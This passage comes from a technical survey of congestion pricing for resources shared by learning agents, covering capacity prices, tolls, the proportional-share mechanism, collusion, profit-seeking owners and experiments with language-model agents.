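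Qiu and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed an earlier learned controller and scaled to a network of more than 33 zones, while the earlier controller could handle only 11 zones of the city. *Dynamic network congestion pricing based on deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a similar design in which controllers in different places share rewards, and reports tests on the Sioux Falls network.

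These controllers have no equivalent of the fixed-point result. A reward for arrivals does not force the tolls to equal the externality, and training can stop at tolls that only improve on earlier ones. Vermeulen, Siebes and Velegrakis (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for road pricing*, found only 19 papers on the subject and analysed 17 in detail. They concluded that the methods are useful, but that researchers have hardly examined whether the methods scale up or work outside the setting they were trained in. The field also lacks standard benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which method is best.

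### Drivers who value time differently

The derivation of the externality toll assumes that an hour is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, minimizing total travel time and minimizing total monetary cost may require different tolls.

Suppose an hour is worth 3 to a fifth of the drivers on the two roads and 0.5 to the rest, so the average is 1. At any toll, the drivers who value time most take the narrow road first.

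| Toll on narrow road | Load on narrow road | Average travel time | Average money value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A toll of 0.25 gives the shortest average travel time, while a toll of 0.60 gives the lowest total cost in money because it reserves the narrow road for the drivers who value time at 3. The 0.60 toll equals the externality in money, since an extra driver delays a fifth of the population, whose time is worth 3. But how much drivers value their time cannot be inferred from the load on the road. If the toll is calculated using the population average of 1, it equals the load and settles at 0.33, which minimises neither travel time nor cost in money.

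In the second simulator of Sharon and colleagues, drivers also differed in how much they valued their time, based on the distribution of US incomes. The tolls still reduced travel times considerably, and the gains were slightly larger (26% in Sioux Falls and 33% in Austin) when the researchers weighted each driver's time by its value. This weighting counts a rich driver's hour for more than a poor driver's, so a city might reasonably prefer to minimise unweighted travel time.

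Tolls that achieve the lowest total travel time exist even when drivers value time differently. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden proved this in 2003 for drivers who all share the same start and destination, and Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian extended it in 2004 to drivers with different starts and destinations. These tolls are shadow prices. A designer can work out the loads that minimise total travel time without knowing what time is worth to anyone, and each road's best load can then serve as its capacity. In the example, the capacity price of a narrow road with a capacity of 0.5 would settle at 0.25.

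## What the resource and the agents must know

A resource can compute a capacity price from its own load and capacity. The other schemes need more information, and all of them also require something of the agents.

| Who | What they must know |
|---|---|
| Resource that sets a capacity price | Its own load and capacity |
| Resource that sets an externality toll | Its own load, and the slope of its delay function at that load |
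| Designer who adjusts tolls by gradient | How each equilibrium load shifts with each toll, and how total cost depends on the loads |
| Designer who learns tolls by trial | The equilibrium loads after each change of tolls, and usually the travel times too |
| Agent that learns from gradients | The prices, how much of each resource each of its options uses, and a noisy estimate of its marginal payoffs |
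| Agent that learns from payoffs alone | Its own cost, and either the prices or the overload on each resource |

Gradient-based design requires the most information, because a toll on one road can shift traffic on every other road. In a network with 76 links, the designer needs 76 × 76 = 5,776 derivatives, one for the effect of each link's toll on each link's traffic. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that some of these methods assume the designer has the derivatives, and that another relies on knowing the agents' learning rule.

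The Hedge agents of Tampubolon and colleagues need to see a noisy cost for every option in every round, including the options they did not use. A driver who took the wide road would have to find out how long the narrow one would have taken, perhaps from a navigation service.

An agent must also know how much each option adds to each load. This is simple when the agents' uses add up, since an 11-kilowatt charger adds 11 kilowatts to a street cable whatever the neighbours do. Tampubolon and Boche note that with other kinds of limit, an agent's effect can depend on everyone else's choices. For example, the heat in a cable rises with the square of the current, so one more car adds more heat when many others are already charging. The operator can avoid this by limiting the current instead of the heat.

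### The agents' learning speed

The guarantee for the capacity price also requires the price step ζ to equal the agents' step γ, a condition the table omits. Tampubolon and colleagues prove their bound on overload only for this case, and a resource cannot observe γ. Their remark that the regulator need not know γ precisely applies only to the leak. Their only evidence for a mismatched price step is the routing simulation described earlier, in which steps ten times too large or too small still reduced overload.

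A small change to their proof removes most of this requirement. When agents overuse a resource, the agents' part of the energy function falls in proportion to γ and the price part rises in proportion to ζ, so the two effects cancel only if ζ = γ. Dividing the agents' part by γ and the price part by ζ makes them cancel for any constant steps, even if each agent has its own step. The leak must then be at least of order γζ, where γ is the step of the fastest agent, so a resource needs to know an upper limit on how fast the agents learn. The average overload still shrinks as 1/√T if all steps are proportional to 1/√T.

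A mismatch still matters because, by the running-total lemma, a resource with a price step a tenth as large must accumulate ten times as much overload to reach the same price.

The modified proof does not cover agents that change their steps at their own pace. It also does not cover agents that weight the price differently from one another, as drivers do if they value time differently. Converting their costs to a common monetary scale can destroy the monotonicity the proof relies on.

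A resource could try to measure how the agents respond to price changes. Suppose 60% of the Hedge drivers in the two-road example are on the narrow road, with γ and β equal to 1. Raising the narrow road's price by 0.1 for one round would lower its share of drivers by about 0.024 in the next round. Ordinary variation in demand could easily hide such a small change, so the resource would have to repeat the experiment many times.

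Tampubolon and colleagues count it as an advantage that the mechanism doesn't have to change when agents join or leave. The formula stays the same, but an operator that expands may have to reduce its price step, because the safe step shrinks as total demand grows.

### Learning tolls from observed traffic

An operator can estimate the slope of a road's delay function from two observations of load and travel time. If the narrow road takes 1 hour at a load of 1 and 0.75 hours at a load of 0.75, the slope is 1. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two loads are close together. If they differ by 0.05 and each travel time is off by 0.02, the estimated slope can be off by 0.8. Once tolls have settled, loads vary little, so the operator has to disturb the loads on purpose to learn more.

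An operator who observes only loads cannot work out the best toll, however many tolls it tries. In the two-road example, any toll between 0 and 1 on the narrow road leads to a load of 1 minus the toll. Now suppose both roads slow down as they fill, with the narrow road taking 0.5x hours and the wide one 1 − 0.5x. Drivers respond to each toll as before, but total travel time is now lowest at a load of 0.75, which requires a toll of 0.25. A toll of 0.5, which was best for the original roads, would give an average trip of half an hour, the same as with no toll.

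*Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the designer has already chosen target loads, for instance to reduce traffic near schools. The designer knows the network and the demand for each trip, and repeatedly posts tolls, observes the equilibrium loads and adjusts the tolls.

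The general method keeps an ellipsoid of candidate delay functions and tolls, and tests the candidate at its centre. If the tolls at the centre do not produce the target loads, then either the candidate delays and tolls are inconsistent with the target, or drivers have taken a route whose candidate delay plus toll is higher than another route's. In both cases the designer can rule out half of the ellipsoid, draw a slightly smaller one around the rest and repeat. The search finds tolls that produce the target loads, though it may never identify the true delay functions. The designer can also exempt some roads from tolls or cap the total toll for a trip.

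*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) lets the designer observe travel times as well as loads to find the tolls that minimize total travel time. It assumes no particular formula for delay, but delays must not fall as load rises, their slopes must not change too abruptly, and the externality must not fall with load. The algorithm approximates each road's best toll by a series of straight lines. Its tolls rise with load so that a small change in tolls does not cause a large jump in traffic. The algorithm also needs measurements at loads that drivers would not normally produce, so it sets exploratory tolls that bring drivers to the point of switching routes. A further small change then lets it learn something about at least one road it has not yet measured.

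*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets tolls using only loads, because it assumes that each road's travel time is fixed. Drivers then don't delay each other below capacity, so the best tolls are shadow prices, and the update is the capacity price without a leak. In each period, drivers with randomly drawn destinations and values of time take their cheapest route, or stay at home if every route costs too much. Being able to stay at home keeps the tolls bounded.

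The benchmark is a planner who knows every trip and every driver's value of time. Both the excess cost relative to this planner and the cumulative overload grow no faster than √T. Jalota and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of excess cost. This can be true only of tolls that respect capacity over the whole period, because without tolls drivers ignore the capacity limits, and in this model their total cost is never higher than the planner's. In simulations of Sioux Falls with time worth roughly $5 to $100 an hour, the rule did better than fixed tolls calculated from average values of time and better than tolls that moved by 10 cents per period regardless of the size of the overload.

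*Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) treats setting tolls as one case of a broader problem. A seller sets prices for a buyer whose utility function is unknown, and sees only what the buyer purchases and the resulting profit. Profit can have many local peaks as a function of prices, but it is concave as a function of the quantities bought. The method therefore searches over quantities and, for each set of quantities it tries, learns which prices make the buyer choose them.

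In the table below, m is the number of roads, d is the number of goods, ε is the permitted error, and s is the maximum rate at which the slope of a delay function can change.

| Work | What the designer observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Equilibrium loads | Target loads after a number of trials polynomial in the size of the problem |
| Cui and colleagues | Equilibrium loads and travel times | Near-lowest total cost after about s × m²/ε trials |
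| Jalota and colleagues | Loads | Average excess cost and average overload of order 1/√T after T periods |
| Roth and colleagues | Noisy purchases and profit | Near-highest profit after about d^9.5/ε⁴ observations |

If delays increase linearly and all drivers share a start and destination, Bhaskar and colleagues need only about m² trials. About m trials are enough on networks built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side, and they prove that no method can use far fewer than m.

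These numbers are large for road traffic. With 76 links, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula of Cui and colleagues gives about 580,000 trials, before any constant factor. Each trial must last until drivers reach equilibrium, so at one trial a day the process would take more than 1,500 years. The bound for noisy purchases grows even faster, by a factor of about 700 when the number of goods doubles. All these figures except the lower bound of m are worst-case guarantees, and a real network may need far fewer trials. Still, the methods suit a simulator or a fast data network better than a city, where the trials would involve real commuters.

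### The size of the message

In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter measured how much information agents must exchange to allocate resources efficiently by counting the numbers needed to confirm that a proposed allocation is efficient. On the two-user link, a price of 2 and shares of 3 and 7 are enough. Each user checks that its own last unit is worth 2, without needing to know the other's utility. With n users, the message consists of the price and all but one of the shares, or n numbers, whereas describing a full utility function could take infinitely many.

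They showed that, in economies with concave utilities, no mechanism can do this with fewer numbers than prices and quantities require. The result needs a technical condition on how messages depend on preferences, because otherwise an agent could pack several numbers into the digits of one. It also applies only to confirming an allocation. Finding the right price can take many rounds, as it did on the two-user link.

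In *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006), Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if the procedure doesn't explicitly use prices. They constructed these prices from the agents' messages.

1. Many utility functions may fit the messages of a given agent. For every other share the agent could have received, take the largest gain over its assigned share that any of these functions allows. This is the price of that other share.
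2. The agent cannot gain by switching at these prices, because its true utility function is one of those considered.
3. The procedure has to be right for every combination of utility functions that fits the messages. The largest gains from any feasible reallocation therefore add up to zero or less, since otherwise the procedure would be wrong for some combination. No reallocation would bring in more revenue, so the prices support the allocation.

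These prices may differ between agents and may apply to whole bundles. If two agents can have any preferences over combinations of 20 indivisible items, the worst case takes at least 184,756 bits, the number of ways to choose 10 of the 20 items.

A single price per unit can therefore carry too little information. In an earlier example, two users of a link with capacity 10 each needed exactly 6 units. Suppose those 6 units are worth 12 to the first user and 9 to the second. At a price between 1.5 and 2 per unit, only the first user buys, which is the best outcome. But the load is then 6, which is below capacity, so the link lowers its price until the second user also buys and the load jumps to 12. If the price step is small, the price hovers around 1.5 and the link is overloaded in two rounds out of three. Any price between 9 and 12 for a whole block of 6 units would support the best outcome,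 but the link doesn't find such a price from load measurements alone.

### Adding requests and forecasts

In Rezazadeh and colleagues' work, rescue agents share one radio channel, and their demand is all-or-nothing because a message is useless unless all of it gets through. In addition to the price, the method uses a short request from each agent.

1. The base station broadcasts an 8-bit price in every one-second slot.
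2. Each agent selects the messages that are worth more than their cost at this price. It sends a 16-bit request stating how much capacity they need and how valuable they are per unit of capacity.
3. The base station grants the most valuable requests first, as long as they fit. It then multiplies the price by exp(demand/capacity − 1). A price that has fallen to zero restarts from a tiny positive value when demand exceeds capacity.

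With six agents, the price and the requests use at most 104 bits per slot, plus 32 bits for each grant. In simulated rescue missions, the best schedule of regular updates needed 4.8 times as much uplink capacity as the scheme to meet the target. In search missions it needed only 1.16 times as much, and the scheme's advantage disappeared when the channel had half the capacity. Rezazadeh and colleagues also tried a central version in which agents reported all their options, but the added signalling outweighed the savings.

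The agents do not need to know precisely what their messages are worth. In tests with a separate channel for each agent, the scheme was still 1.3 to 9.6 times as efficient as regular updates when estimates of that worth were typically off by a factor of seven. The advantage disappeared in the standard search task when the values were unrelated to the messages' content. However, these agents work as a team. A self-interested agent could overstate the value of its messages to be served first, which isn't possible when a resource responds only to its load.

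Forecasts address another limitation of the capacity price, which is that it rises only after an overload. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that predicts how a population of agents will respond to a cost signal. The agents are automated policies that reorder individual products and share a limited capacity for incoming stock. One neural network predicts the total inflow for a proposed series of costs. Another predicts the series of costs that would keep the inflow within a given capacity plan. Both use a summary of the agents' recent histories.

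In simulations where the mix of products shifted towards high or low demand, forecast errors were 16–19% lower and capacity violations 20–51% lower than with models that ignored the population's make-up. A sample of about 20,000 products was almost as informative as all 500,000. When Wang and colleagues compared forecasts with real inflows under a reduced capacity target, the average error was 11.1%, compared with 18.1% for a model that used only population totals and 13.3% for one that forecast each product separately. The researchers have not yet tested the predicted costs outside the simulator.

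The totals may be enough for setting prices in ordinary conditions. In a simulated test of capacity control, the average violation was 1.6% with costs predicted from the agents' histories and 2.0% with costs predicted from totals. Training also requires a realistic simulator that includes the agents' decision rules. A company that runs all the agents can build one, but independent agents have little reason to share their histories and decision rules.

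### What loads and prices reveal

Tampubolon and colleagues and Jalota and colleagues both describe their pricing as privacy-preserving, because the resource does not collect preferences or individual routes. This does not limit what others can infer from the published prices. Anyone who knows the update rule can run it backwards. Whenever the new price is above zero,

load = capacity + (new price − (1 − η) × old price) / ζ.

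On the two-user link, for example, the price rose from 1.00 to 1.50 with ζ = 0.05 and no leak, so the load must have been 10 + 0.5/0.05 = 20. On a street cable with a positive price, a neighbour could see the load jump by 11 kilowatts and conclude that someone had come home and plugged in a car. With only two users, each can calculate the other's exact use by subtracting its own from the total.

A resource can set its price without knowing who uses it, but to charge self-interested agents correctly, it needs some record of what each one used. A record of one agent's use at different prices reveals its preferences. For example, the first user on the link takes 6 units at a price of 1 and 4 units at 1.5, so its sixth unit is worth about 1 to that user and its fourth about 1.5.

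*Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) gives an efficient algorithm for a merchant who sees only what a customer buys at posted prices. The merchant infers at least part of the customer's utility function, then sets prices to maximise profit. The method assumes that the customer has a budget and values every unit of a given good equally. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020) studies similar inference from a stream of choices by an agent who does not try to mislead the learner. It notes that the agent may benefit from this, as when a streaming service learns what a viewer likes.

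A resource could hide individual arrivals by adding random noise to the price it broadcasts, while using the exact price for its own updates. The overload bound of Tampubolon and colleagues would keep its order, because it already allows for noise in the agents' costs, and noise in the price affects the agents' scores in the same way. But an observer can average out the noise over many days, so a car that starts charging at six every evening would still be visible in the averaged prices.

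## Agents that manipulate the price and owners that seek profit

The pricing schemes described so far work best when agents treat the price as given and the resource's owner wants only to relieve congestion. But a large agent may gain by demanding less to lower the price, and an owner that keeps the revenue may gain by charging more than the cost of congestion.

### Paying for a share

In the scheme of Kelly and colleagues, known as the proportional-share or Kelly mechanism, each agent names its payment and receives capacity in proportion to it. The price per unit is the sum of the payments divided by the capacity, so the load always equals the capacity.

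On the two-user link, price-taking users pay 6 and 14 at the clearing price of 2, and neither sees a reason to change its payment. But a user's payment also affects the price. If the first user pays 7 instead of 6, it gets only a third of a unit more, so the extra capacity costs 3 per unit. If the second user pays 15 instead of 14, it gets only a seventh of a unit more, which costs 7 per unit.

In general, a small amount of extra capacity costs an agent price/(1 − s) per unit, where s is the fraction of the capacity it already has. A price-anticipating agent takes this into account and settles where

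marginal value × (1 − s) = price.

The table compares the two kinds of behaviour on the two-user link.

| | Price-taking | Price-anticipating |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| First user's share | 3.00 | 3.96 |
| Second user's share | 7.00 | 6.04 |
| First user's utility minus payment | 0.59 | 4.63 |
| Second user's utility minus payment | 13.24 | 19.65 |
| Total utility | 33.83 | 33.44 |
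| Revenue | 20.00 | 9.17 |

Both users pay less, but the second cuts its payment more because it has more influence on the price. Its last unit of capacity is now worth 2.32, while the first user's is worth 1.52, so moving capacity to the second user would raise total utility. The loss in total utility is small, but the price has become a poor guide to investment, because an extra unit of capacity would still be worth about 2 to the users, more than twice the price.

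Agents can learn to behave this way. In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) studied agents with logarithmic utilities that play this game repeatedly and see the others' total payment after each round. They proved that payments converge to the price-anticipating equilibrium if all agents play a best response to the previous round. Two gradient-based learning rules also converge if the agents' utilities differ only by a constant factor, as on the two-user link. In simulations where agents used different rules, payments sometimes did not converge, but average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium values.

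### How much utility is lost

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that price-anticipating agents get at least three quarters of the maximum total utility. The theorem assumes that at least two agents share the link, and that each agent's utility is smooth, concave, strictly increasing, measured in money, and nonnegative at a share of zero.

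1. Replace each agent's utility with a straight line that has the same slope as the utility at the agent's equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same because it depends only on these slopes, and the ratio of equilibrium utility to the best possible utility can only fall.
2. With straight lines, the best allocation gives the whole link to the agent with the highest value per unit. Let that value and the capacity both be 1, so the best total is 1.
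3. If this agent gets a share s in equilibrium, the price is 1 − s. The other agents that receive capacity value each unit at no less than the price, so the total is at least s + (1 − s)². This is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The worst case is therefore one large agent that values each unit at 1 and many tiny agents that value each unit at about 1/2. The large agent takes only half the link, because taking more would raise the price of every unit it buys.

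The loss shrinks when every agent is small. If no agent has more than a fraction s of the capacity, the marginal values of all agents that receive capacity lie between the price and price/(1 − s), so moving capacity between them gains little. The argument in the proof then guarantees at least a fraction 1 − s of the best total utility, or 99% if no agent has more than 1% of the link. Neither guarantee covers the logarithmic users, because their utility at zero is minus infinity, but their marginal values also converge as each user's share of the capacity shrinks. With a hundred users of each type and a hundred times the capacity, the price is 1.99 and users of the two types receive 3.01 and 6.99 each.

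Johari and Tsitsiklis extended the three-quarters bound to networks in which agents pay for each link separately. They had to change the rules slightly for links that never fill up. Each agent on such a link wants to pay as little as possible, but an agent that pays nothing gets no capacity, so there may be no equilibrium. The modified rules let an agent request capacity for free on a link where nobody else pays.

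A different allocation formula can reduce the loss further. In *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026) divide the resource in proportion to each agent's bid raised to the power 1/α, and charge everyone the same price per unit. With α = 1, this is the proportional-share mechanism. The formula guarantees a fraction (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² of the best total utility, which is 89% for α = 1/4 and 99% for α = 1/100. On the two-user link, α = 1/4 gives shares of 3.54 and 6.46, closer to the best split. But α can't be zero, because the mechanism then becomes an auction in which the highest bidders split everything equally. With n agents, the best total utility can then be n/2 times the total the agents get.

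### Holding back to lower a capacity price

With a capacity price, an agent's use affects only later prices, and even a large Hedge agent ignores this effect. An agent that plans ahead can do better. If the first user on the link remains a price-taker, the second does best by using a steady 5.25 units. The price then settles at 1.26, and the second user's utility minus payment rises from 13.24 to 16.58. Total utility falls to 32.57, lower than when both users anticipate the price in the proportional-share mechanism.

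If both users cut their use together, they can bring the price to zero. With a price step of 0.05 and no leak, lowering the price from 2 to zero takes 40 units of unused capacity in total. The users could leave that much unused by using 2.4 and 5.6 units for 20 rounds. During that time, they would lose 89 in utility but save 232 in payments. They could then return to 3 and 7 units and pay nothing, since a load equal to the capacity doesn't raise the price. A leak makes this easier, because with a leak of 0.05, keeping the load at capacity is enough to halve the price about every 14 rounds.

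Afterwards the link is shared well without being overloaded, and only the owner loses. But the agreement is fragile. At a price of zero, the first user could gain 1.73 by taking a fourth unit for one round. The price would then rise by 0.05, costing that user only 0.15 in each later round until somebody holds back again. With more agents, each pays a smaller share of the price increase it causes, and a free link also attracts newcomers. Agents holding back together is therefore most plausible when there are only a few long-term users, or when one company runs many of the agents and considers their total payments.

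Agents reduce efficiency when they jointly cut their use to lower an externality toll. In the two-road example, drivers acting as a group would minimise delay plus tolls by sending only a quarter of the traffic down the narrow road. Their average cost including tolls would fall from 1 to 0.875, but average travel time would rise from 0.75 to 0.81.

### Learners that cooperate without an agreement

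Simple learners that don't communicate sometimes share a resource better than an equilibrium predicts. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 Q-learners in the Braess network with its shortcut and no price. Each agent's cost in this network is 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 under the best split. Each agent picked a route at random 1% of the time. The simulations ran for 100,000 rounds, with 40 repetitions for each setting.

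The agents often moved in cycles. The average cost dropped suddenly towards the optimum, then rose slowly as agents rediscovered the shortcut, which costs only 1 when nobody else uses it. These cycles depend on outdated information, since an agent updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken. Average costs were lowest when all agents learned quickly, giving each new observation a weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

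But a self-interested designer would not choose such a weight. If everyone else uses 0.6, an agent does best with about 0.01, which averages out the noise the others create. If everyone else learns slowly, an agent does better by learning fast. Carissimo and colleagues found no learning rate that a designer would want to keep if everyone else used it too. Information creates a similar conflict. Each agent benefits from seeing the costs of routes it didn't take, but when all agents see them quickly, the cycles disappear and the group is worse off.

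Users benefit from cooperating in this game because they overuse the shortcut at equilibrium. The result doesn't show whether learners would use it less in order to lower a price that responds to use. The Q-learners here respond only to immediate rewards, so they cannot weigh a lower price later against less use now. Agents that also value future rewards and remember past prices could in principle learn to do this.

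### Why an owner charges more than the cost of congestion

Suppose a link has capacity 10 and demand of 16 − 2p at price p. The capacity price settles at 3, where the load is 10 and the revenue is 30. An owner that wants profit would charge 4, which reduces the load to 8 but raises the revenue to 32. The owner gains 2 per round, while the group loses 7 in utility because 2 units of capacity go unused. The owner can get this price without changing the update rule by declaring a capacity of 8, since the ordinary capacity price then settles at 4.

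Profit-seeking doesn't always distort use. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2007), in *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*, consider many small users who all value a trip equally and choose between parallel routes. A monopolist that owns every route can charge each user the full value of the trip minus the delay, which leaves users with no net benefit. Its profit then equals the total value of all trips minus the total delay, so the most profitable tolls also produce the most efficient traffic. If users valued the trip differently from one another, a monopolist charging everyone the same toll could profit from pricing some of them out, as in the previous example.

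*Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives a similar result for a rush-hour bottleneck where travellers have an alternative to driving. A time-varying toll can replace queueing time with payments, so the operator earns revenue without changing drivers' total costs. The toll that maximises revenue therefore has the same shape over time as the one that minimises total cost, but the operator sets the length of its peak to maximise revenue.

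A price-setting owner can also help when users coordinate badly on their own. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) describe a bar that learns to set prices for customers who enjoy it only when it isn't crowded. They argue that pricing could raise total welfare if attendance would otherwise swing widely, but might lower it if customers already coordinate well. They don't test this with experiments.

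### What competition changes

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give an example in which competition lowers tolls but increases delay. One unit of traffic splits between two routes, with delays of x²/3 on the first and 2x/3 on the second. The table uses a value of 1 for each trip.

| Arrangement | Traffic on first route | Toll, first route | Toll, second route | Average delay | Delay plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
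| No tolls | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.18 |
| Externality tolls | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.173 | 0.44 |
| One owner of both routes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.173 | 1.00 |
| A separate owner for each route | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.183 | 0.72 |

Users pay less with two owners than with one, but the average delay is higher than with no tolls. When one owner raises its toll, some of its traffic moves to the rival route and slows that route down, so the owner loses fewer customers than it would if delays were constant. Each owner's toll therefore equals its traffic times the sum of both routes' delay slopes, whereas the externality toll uses only the slope of its own route. The extra charge is larger on the first route, which pushes too much traffic onto the second.

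Acemoglu and Ozdaglar proved that when route owners set tolls for profit, the total value of trips minus delay is at least 5/6 of the best possible if empty routes have no delay. The bound is slightly lower, about 83%, if empty routes do have delay. Both bounds hold for any number of routes and owners, provided the owners settle on fixed tolls.

The owners' tolls might not settle if delay rises steeply near a capacity limit. Suppose one route never has any delay, and the other has none up to 60% of the traffic but can't carry more than that. At any pair of tolls, at least one owner wants to change its own. In the only equilibrium, both owners choose their tolls at random between 40% and 100% of the value of a trip. Such equilibria are much more efficient on average than in their worst outcomes, which can be arbitrarily bad.

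### Owners that learn their prices

Zai and Berry (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, simulated firms that sell access to the same congestible resource. Each firm used deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) to choose among ten prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Customers went to the cheapest firm, and total demand fell as price and congestion rose.

With two firms, prices of 0.05 and 0.15 are both equilibria, and the firms learned to charge 0.15. When they stopped experimenting sooner, they settled at about 0.35, above any equilibrium of a single round. Firms that remembered more past prices also tended to charge more. With three firms, the price fell to 0.05, the only equilibrium, although less experimentation could raise it again. The published learning curves show that such collusion can happen, but they are individual examples and don't measure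 how often it does.

Higher prices can increase total surplus in this market, because the firms share one resource and a firm that undercuts its rivals ignores most of the congestion it causes. If the congestion cost per customer equals the load, the price that maximises total surplus is 1/3. A price of 0.05 would give 18% less surplus, while the collusive price of 0.35 would be almost optimal. Customers would still prefer 0.05, because the firms would keep the gains from the higher price.

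In *Adaptive Pricing and Learning in the Multi-Market Routing Problem*, Koohy, Yazdanpanah and colleagues studied toll-setters that each own a separate road. The owners used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy changes in each update. At each step, an owner could raise or lower its toll by 1 or leave it unchanged, and its reward was its revenue. Drivers valued time differently and chose roads by a logit rule.

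In the simplest test, two roads had fixed travel times of 15 and 30 steps, and the equilibrium tolls were 11 and 6. With 500 drivers, the owners learned tolls of 17.66 and 10.56 and earned 46% more than in equilibrium. With 600 to 1,000 drivers, they earned 3% to 12% more. The learned tolls were above equilibrium in every case, though Koohy and colleagues describe them as close to it. The test doesn't show whether the owners had learned to collude or had not finished learning.

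When there was congestion, the learned tolls usually gave shorter travel times than random tolls, but at 700 drivers the average trip took 52 steps with learned tolls and 40 with random ones. A better comparison is with fixed tolls that the researchers chose to minimise travel time, knowing the demand in advance. At 750 drivers, trips took 31 steps with these tolls and 117 with the profit-seeking ones.

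Results also depended on the network. With five parallel roads, learned tolls reduced both travel time and drivers' total cost compared with random tolls. On part of the Sioux Falls network, they reduced travel time by 11% but more than tripled drivers' total cost, from 31 to 100. One possible reason is that a trip there can cross several tolled links, and each owner adds a markup without considering the effect on other owners' traffic.

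A public authority can counteract a profit-seeking company's pricing. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach in multimodal transportation* (2026) simulates a ride-sharing company that learns to maximise profit. The company's prices fluctuated noticeably, partly because it raised them again when requests went unmet. When an authority learned to offer incentives for public transport, buses and trains absorbed some of the demand as ride prices rose. Such incentives cost public money, and the authority must keep adapting to the company's prices.

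### Safeguards and their costs

If an owner publishes its update rule, an auditor can recalculate every price from the load and the capacity. This prevents secret markups but not a false capacity figure, so the auditor must also inspect the resource. The owner can no longer raise prices ahead of a predicted rush unless the rule includes the forecast. Publishing the rule also lets agents calculate how far the price will fall if they hold back demand, and since they can then work out the load from the price, members of a cartel can tell when somebody has cheated. If the owner's program learns from customer behaviour, customers who understand it might distort the data to get lower prices, a risk that Polenakis and colleagues mention but do not analyse.

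A price cap limits markups directly. On the link with demand of 16 − 2p, a cap of 3 would make the profit-seeking owner fill the link. But if demand rose to 20 − 2p, the load under the same cap would be 14, 40% over capacity. A uniform cap can also prevent tolls from steering traffic. In the example with two owners, both would charge the maximum under a cap of 0.25. Equal tolls divide traffic the same way as no tolls, so the average delay would be 0.179 instead of the optimal 0.173. Koohy and colleagues cite work by Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen that bounds the inefficiency of such caps on parallel roads with straight-line delays.

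Returning the revenue to users removes the owner's reason to overcharge. It also removes the users' shared reason to hold back demand to lower the price, because a lower price no longer saves the group money. In the two-road example, drivers who got their tolls back would, as a group, prefer the even split. Without the revenue, the owner needs another way to pay for maintenance and new capacity.

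The refund must not depend on an agent's own use, or it cancels part of the price. Equal refunds nearly meet this condition when there are many agents, but they give light users a reason to want higher prices. If the two users on the link split the revenue equally, the first pays 30% of it and gets 50% back, so it would gain from a higher price. It could raise the price by deliberately overloading the link for a few rounds. Software agents might also register under several names to collect more refunds, so the operator would have to verify identities, which a capacity price alone does not require.

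## How agents built on language models behave

The guarantee for the capacity price covers agents that run mirror descent. They use a resource less when its price rises, change their choices in small steps, learn from payoff estimates that are correct on average, and treat the price as given. An agent built on a language model need not do any of this. In each round it reads a description of the situation and writes a choice, and describing the same situation differently can change that choice.

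Language models can behave like no-regret learners in simple settings. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that when models saw the cost of every option, their regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds. Results from experiments on shared resources are less encouraging, and most of these experiments have no price, so they show how agents respond to crowding but not whether a charge would correct it.

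### Requests for a limited resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents, each built on a small language model, repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The resource had no price. An agent gained a point for requesting it when there was room or staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and had at most 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Each model received the number of agents that had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Separate code turned this prediction into a probability of requesting the resource, and some agents tended to do the opposite of what their model's prediction suggested.

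Johnson compared a simple population with ones that had a mix of models, reinforcement learning and a tendency to form groups. The more elaborate populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when capacity was below about half the number of agents, but almost never overloaded it when capacity was plentiful. Grouping limits how many agents move together. With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

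The comparison shows less about language models than the title suggests. In the simplest population, each agent requests at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, so its behaviour matches the capacity from the start. The other agents have to adapt without knowing the capacity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that identical models are safer than a mix. The groups also come from added code, not from the models.

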